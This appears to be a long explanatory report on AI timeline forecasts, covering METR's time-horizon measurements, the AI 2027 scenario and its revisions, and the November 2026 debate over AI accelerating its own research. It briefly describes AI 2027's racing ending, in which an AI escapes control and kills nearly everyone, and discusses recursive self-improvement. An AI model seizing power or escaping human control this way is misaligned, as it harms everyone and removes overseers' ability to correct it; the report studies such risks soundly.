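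Some of the panel's early results were easy to misread. The institute described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest match. The average expert thought 23% would choose rapid progress, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share differs from a probability, since an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute changed the wording after critics objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

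*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) also describes a framing effect from the institute's earlier work that was much larger than the twenty-year difference from reversing a question. People asked to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those asked to state it as one chance in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave an answer 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million.

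*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when the panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AGI. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

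Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. If it does arrive, they gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional chances are therefore 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between them puts the median in the late 2050s. This is later than the 2023 survey's median of 2047, although the panel answered more than two years later and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

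It is also almost three decades after the Metaculus median for general AI. The definitions explain some of the difference, because a system can pass four tests long before it outperforms most professionals in every office occupation. The forecasters also differ, because the institute recruits experts while anyone may forecast on Metaculus. People who choose a question about general AI are probably more interested in it than those experts are, and perhaps more inclined to expect it soon.

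### Whether experts are systematically late

The panel's shorter-term forecasts have a poor record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems in a very hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

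The spring 2026 round included forecasts of the longest software tasks AI could complete. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, a stricter standard than the 50% that METR also reports. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

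The median expert thought that AI would not be able to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so the forecast implies about three years per doubling. A single new model had just doubled the length of the tasks AI could complete.

AI researchers have also overestimated how long AI would take to learn specific tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could do so by 2023.

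Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thought heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd said he had underestimated progress too, although critics had accused him of repeating company hype in his March 2025 forecasts.

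Superforecasters seem to have learned from this. They expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected them by 2030, and they now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked panel members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.5 to 7.9, and the average expert's rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

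Forecasters who predicted test results too late haven't necessarily predicted human-level AI too late, since people who agree about tests can disagree by decades about what follows from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. To illustrate the disagreement, Epoch AI compared Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

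If success on tests distinguished forecasters who expect early dates from those who expect late ones, their scores should have differed. Both sides now expect fast progress on tests, so observing it can't do much to show which is right. Tests also favour AI, because they consist of well-defined problems that a computer can mark, and developers train their systems to do well on such problems.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later, which suggests that their first guesses about physical work had been too early. They moved their dates for automating AI researchers earlier. Shifting every expert forecast earlier would therefore make the one for truck drivers worse. The correction is more reasonable for intellectual work, which is the part of Grace's definition that matters most for a transition to superior minds.

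Even on tests, not all forecasters predicted progress too late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had made forecasts for 2025 were collectively "about right on benchmarks". They were a self-selected group who mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. But they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Revenue growth is harder for sceptics to dismiss than a test score, because customers were paying for systems they found useful. Still, revenue can grow very quickly while people remain necessary for most of the work. Forecasters need questions about how much work companies hand over to AI entirely to distinguish Lifland's view from Erdil's, and few of the published forecasts cover that.

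## The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

*AI 2027* forecasts when an AI company could hand its own research over to AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with appendices explaining the forecasts behind it. The title gives the year the team thought most likely, which was earlier than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median estimates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the appendix on timing, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its colleagues expected, according to a page that Longterm Wiki saved.

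### From automated coding to superintelligence

OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems, each of which helps to develop the next. The first big milestone is a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the company's best programmers faster and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. In autumn 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control of its systems. In the other, it keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The dates below follow the second ending.

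| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed of AI research, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| AI researcher far beyond any human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

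The last two columns show how superintelligence could follow so soon. If research accelerates smoothly from 5 to 25 times the human pace, work that would take humans four years takes about four months. The next 19 years of work take a little over two months, and the last 95 take about six weeks. If research stayed at five times the human pace, the same 118 years of work would take almost 24 years. The speeds and amounts of work are the team's own estimates, and nobody had observed anything like them.

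The forecast therefore has two parts, the date when AI automates coding and the speed of everything afterwards, and the team had measurements for only the first.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of those measurements came from METR, the AI evaluation group. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

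1. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where it crosses 50%.

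The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon is much shorter when higher reliability is required. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

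A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR times are new to each problem, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knew the project would often be quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can replace an experienced employee for two hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and a computer can mark the answers.

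### The shrinking doubling time

METR initially found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth appears faster in recent years, and the estimated rate also depends on the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for the original 170 tasks and for a revised set of 228.

| Systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
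|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the earliest systems) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress since 2023 look faster although the systems had not changed. But both sets of tasks show the same shortening. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had taken up a sizeable share of companies' computing and could no longer expand so quickly.

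In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The horizon would reach that length in about four years, in 2030, if each doubling takes seven months, or in two years, in 2028, if each takes 105 days.

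The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model a few months earlier, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The table repeats the calculation across that range.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Time at 7 months each | Time at 105 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
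| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |

A twelvefold uncertainty about the starting point shifts the date by about one year on the fast trend and two on the slow one, which is about as much as the choice of trend does.

Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too cautious.

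### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown predicted in the forum post had not appeared. At this rate, task length would grow from 40 hours to a working year in another 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, reaching it in about mid-2028.

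To get this result, METR had to add much longer tasks, and most of their lengths are estimates. Timing several experts on a month-long task is slow and expensive, and some of the experts fail. Even in the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. If a system can do almost every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time depends on a handful of results, so the error range becomes very wide.

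Two outsiders have checked how much these weaknesses matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or four months at the current rate. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this possible bias remains untested.

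The other check was whether each doubling is an equal step for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The best systems crossed most of the easy range in 2024, so some of that year's acceleration may come from the choice of scale. But they have been well past that range since early 2025, and their horizons have kept doubling quickly.

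### The assumed shape of the curve

The AI 2027 team used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. In one, they extended METR's trend until it reached the time horizon they thought such a system would need. In the other, they estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for everything the tests left out, such as working with very large programs. Each forecaster supplied a range for every uncertain quantity, and the team ran the model many times, as Sandberg had for brain emulation.

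In many of these runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. This kind of growth is called superexponential, and like von Foerster's population curve, it reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows the time needed to reach various horizons with and without the 10% reduction.

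| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | One working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | One working month | 69 months | 36 months |
| Any | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

If each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the last, the starting level has little effect on the forecast date. In the model, an AI sixty times less able at the start would reach the goal only eight months later. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this point in June 2025, in the longest critique of the model. He argued that the team had assumed the shape of the curve with little evidence, and that this assumption was much of the reason the date was so early. He also found errors in the model and showed that a widely shared graph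 didn't match the curve the model used. Lifland accepted several of these points and corrected the model, but still thought superexponential growth likely enough to include.

METR's data up to March 2025 supported titotal, since steady exponential growth fitted them much better than a curve that reaches infinity. The team's case for expecting a change was mainly theoretical. As Todd summarised it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A commenter on his article answered that this isn't true of people, since junior programmers can learn to handle a feature that takes weeks without being able to direct a project that takes years. This is a good objection to the claim that the curve will reach infinity soon, but some acceleration remains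 plausible because most human programmers do eventually learn to run long projects.

Later data don't show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to about forty hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in 19 months. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits this rise, but so does one that began at 4.5 months and shrank by 10% with each doubling. The horizon would reach a working year in about May 2028 if the doubling time is constant, and in about September 2027 if it keeps shrinking.

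The scenario's graph was more aggressive than either. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes at 80% success, commenters on tdo's post noted that the graph's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year. The best result METR had published by May 2026 was 3.1 hours.

More basically, the shape of such a curve may not mean anything. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that AI capability has no scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, "exponential" describes only the growth of a particular measure, and the underlying ability could be growing differently. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting when the measure will reach a certain value, but only if that value corresponds to something important, and nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding.

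### Whether the horizon applies to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the measure overstates AI's abilities because the tasks are so tidy. No model had succeeded on even 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues had reported this weakness themselves, but found that systems were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found exponential trends there too, though at very different levels. If progress on messy work trails progress on tidy work by a constant interval, the predicted events will arrive later than forecast by a fixed amount of time, but the forecast will still be correct in outline.

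In November 2026 the novelist and investor Ramez Naam presented evidence that the gap between forecasts and results is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work their staff gave to AI. Naam estimated the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, at 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and those implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

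A constant 100-fold gap would delay the forecast by about two years, because closing it would take 6.6 doublings at 3.6 months each. But according to Naam, the gap had roughly tripled since June. If that continued, the horizon on real work would be growing much more slowly than METR's trend, and the delay would keep increasing.

The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons. He acknowledged objections that this index might not be the best measure and that some of the tasks staff assigned might be impossible for anyone. He also had no comparable figures from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, in the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, which is evidence that the gap is real.

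METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they are improving. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every system a year earlier had been clearly below it. There were few tests, but they matter for *AI 2027* because the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher requires this kind of judgement.

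### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's separate models of timing and takeoff with a single one. Its first stage ends with the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, automated researchers drive an intelligence explosion, if one occurs.

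The model treats research as a combination of labour and computing power. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds labour that improves the software further. But a company with a million automated programmers still has to wait for its experiments to run, so extra coding alone has limited effect. Better research taste gets more from each experiment. Progress keeps accelerating only if these gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new improvements, as in the version of Solomonoff's equations where ideas get harder to find.

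The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland had already forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than the old model's date of December 2028, to allow for mistakes that nobody had yet found.

The new model still relied on METR's horizon to date the automated coder. By August 2026 the team considered this a serious weakness, because any threshold was a guess and forecasters disagreed widely about the curve. They gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that the automated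 coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Estimate of uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

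Uplift has a more meaningful threshold than the horizon, but it is harder to measure. The survey was an informal poll, and METR had earlier found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The low figure comes from a METR study whose volunteers probably included too few of the people who benefit most. Plausible estimates of present uplift therefore give dates that span three years, even with the same assumptions about the future trend.

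The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue to estimate when it would reach the level they expected at the time coding was automated. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the threshold for all three methods, and the team admitted that their existing views might have influenced their choices.

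### Revisions and grades up to August 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later with its December 2025 model, then earlier in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. The project introduced the April update with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The August update also added to the model the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

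Kokotajlo and Lifland have also graded the scenario against events. *AI 2027* predicted that by the end of summer 2025 AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but the best score that August was about 75%. By August 2026 they judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included. They had already dropped the older test predictions from the calculation, so the figure describes recent progress better than the scenario's whole record.

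AI 2027's section for early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to what happened. Its mid-2026 section was not, because China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort as the story described. The scenario put Chinese AI about six months behind the American leader, and the gap was four months according to one index. The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which didn't rise at all in the survey the team had chosen.

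Kokotajlo also used these grades to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The same calculation moves the scenario's superintelligence from December 2027 to late 2028 or the second half of 2029. It assumes that events will keep following the scenario at a slower pace, including its sudden acceleration in 2027, which nobody could yet grade.

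Brendan Halstead joined the forecasts in August. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because of obstacles the model might have missed. Kokotajlo expected the milestones earliest. In August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues recalled this forecast in November, when the whole team moved that milestone to 2027. After sixteen months of revisions, Kokotajlo was again close to the 2028 median he had held when the scenario came out.

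## The November 2026 dispute over superintelligence in 2027

In November 2026, people who follow AI closely began to argue over whether superintelligence could arrive within about a year. The argument started with a report that the evaluation group METR released on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated whether AI was already speeding up the development of better AI, the process that Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

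### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They did around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

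The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, which METR did not try itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that METR learned when each model became available to most of the company's employees. Without those dates, an outsider can't tell how fast a company is progressing, because a model may help build its successor long before its release.

Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also admitted that the redactions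 made METR's work harder to check.

METR disclosed other facts relevant to its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that progress had doubled.

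### How firm the doubling is

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can check the part that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

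That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates from other methods of analysis range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these methods fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

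It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump, and the difference can matter a lot in a short series. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's scores were rising by about 15.5 points a year until the end of 2025. Anthropic calculated that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with its model Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure is so high because it comes from only two months, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored about eight points more than its predecessor.

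If Mythos was a one-off success, the recent trend is a poor basis for forecasting 2027. The unreleased models make a one-off less likely, because they continued to improve quickly after Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that someone who looked only at public models could still believe in a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models ruled this out. A jump followed by faster progress remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted quite well.

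METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, although staff saw early signs that it might soon.

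Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two, as the threshold for saying that AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was not yet that large. In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported that Anthropic had said in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's findings,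 it seemed to her that Anthropic had already met it.

### Cotra's calculation

AI may have to make researchers far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, because researchers are only one of the things progress depends on. Cotra estimated how much faster. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption:

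1. AI improves through better software and more training computing. If software supplied half of past progress and computing keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total requires software to improve three times as fast. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
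2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two are equally important and that the computing available for experiments stays on its old trend. In the usual economic formula, labour must then increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which is between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, and AI has to supply the rest. After several months of this, Cotra guessed that the necessary labour uplift was about 10 times.

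A tenfold uplift is worth much more than a staff ten times as large, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compared the uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

Squaring in the second step magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table shows the results of the first two steps for several values of the overall speed-up, assuming software accounted for half of past progress.

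| Overall speed-up | Labour uplift if AI caused all of it | Labour uplift if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 18 times |

METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 therefore implies a labour uplift of about 2 to 25, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra acknowledged that a figure substantially above or below 10 was plausible.

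She found some support in informal polls at Anthropic, where staff used emoji to report how much the latest internal model sped up their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR considered this very loose evidence. People can also easily feel faster without getting results sooner, since an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers.

If better AI makes researchers faster still, progress will accelerate further. Cotra wrote that simply extending this process implies superintelligence within a year. As in Solomonoff's equations, the date depends on whether research speeds up faster than improvements become harder to find. METR's public findings show that the feedback has begun, but they can't show how long it will last.

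### The AI Futures Project's revision

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027. At the same time, its members gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development.

Lifland and colleagues said METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

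| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
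| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at its recent pace, without accelerating further. It gives two dates because the calculation can be run with or without uncertainty in the inputs. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date. Lifland and his colleagues thought staff might exaggerate their own uplift, which would make that date too early. But the method also ignores the extra speed that automation would bring, which would make the date too late.

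For the fourth method, the team noticed that a one-point gain on the index now seemed to increase research speed more than it once did. The earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so all the acceleration is recent. The later date assumes that the staff reports are accurate. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more computing power.

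For the last method, the team ran its existing model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution matched 1.7 in November 2026. In most of these runs, AI already had about as much research taste as a typical human researcher, which is more than the simple extrapolation assumes, and further automation made it improve faster. This is why the median is February. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth than most of these runs had, the date moved later.

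These methods are less independent than the number of rows suggests. Nearly all of them use data from Anthropic, much of it from the same months, so an error in measuring the company's progress would shift most of the dates in the same direction.

The team admitted that its model had not predicted anything like this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They looked for the mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion.

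When an observation is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a doubling a 4% chance of being real, and believes METR would be twenty times as likely to report one if it were real as if it were not. After METR's report, that chance rises to about 45%. It would be higher for someone with other reasons to expect a speed-up, such as earlier statements from the companies. But keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 assumes that METR's estimate is correct and ignores the chance that the true figure is nearer 1.3.

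### Christiano, Patel and others

Some forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also gave early dates. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. He meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them.

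The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had argued for a year and a half, and still thinks, that AI systems lack basic learning abilities that people have and that this makes them less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs, but said he now expects superintelligence by 2030. One critic, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what Patel described, had asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel answered that AI can be frustrating in an ordinary office and still speed up research at a company whose staff build it and know how to use it.

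In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that enormous changes might come "within months rather than years", and that Christiano's interview had pushed him further in that direction. He was reacting to Christiano's judgement as well as to METR's data. When forecasters learn from one another, the number who agree overstates how much evidence there is.

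Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, remained doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from 27 November, he and Kokotajlo agreed that they differed mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding much better ways to use fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, so that ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

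A forecaster can give a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and still have a median of 2040, because most of the remaining probability lies much later. Both men thought even the lower figure was high enough to require serious planning. They also made predictions that people can check sooner. Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

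### How much faster AI makes researchers

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely accepted its findings, then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), published on 22 November, questioned the large labour uplift behind the early dates.

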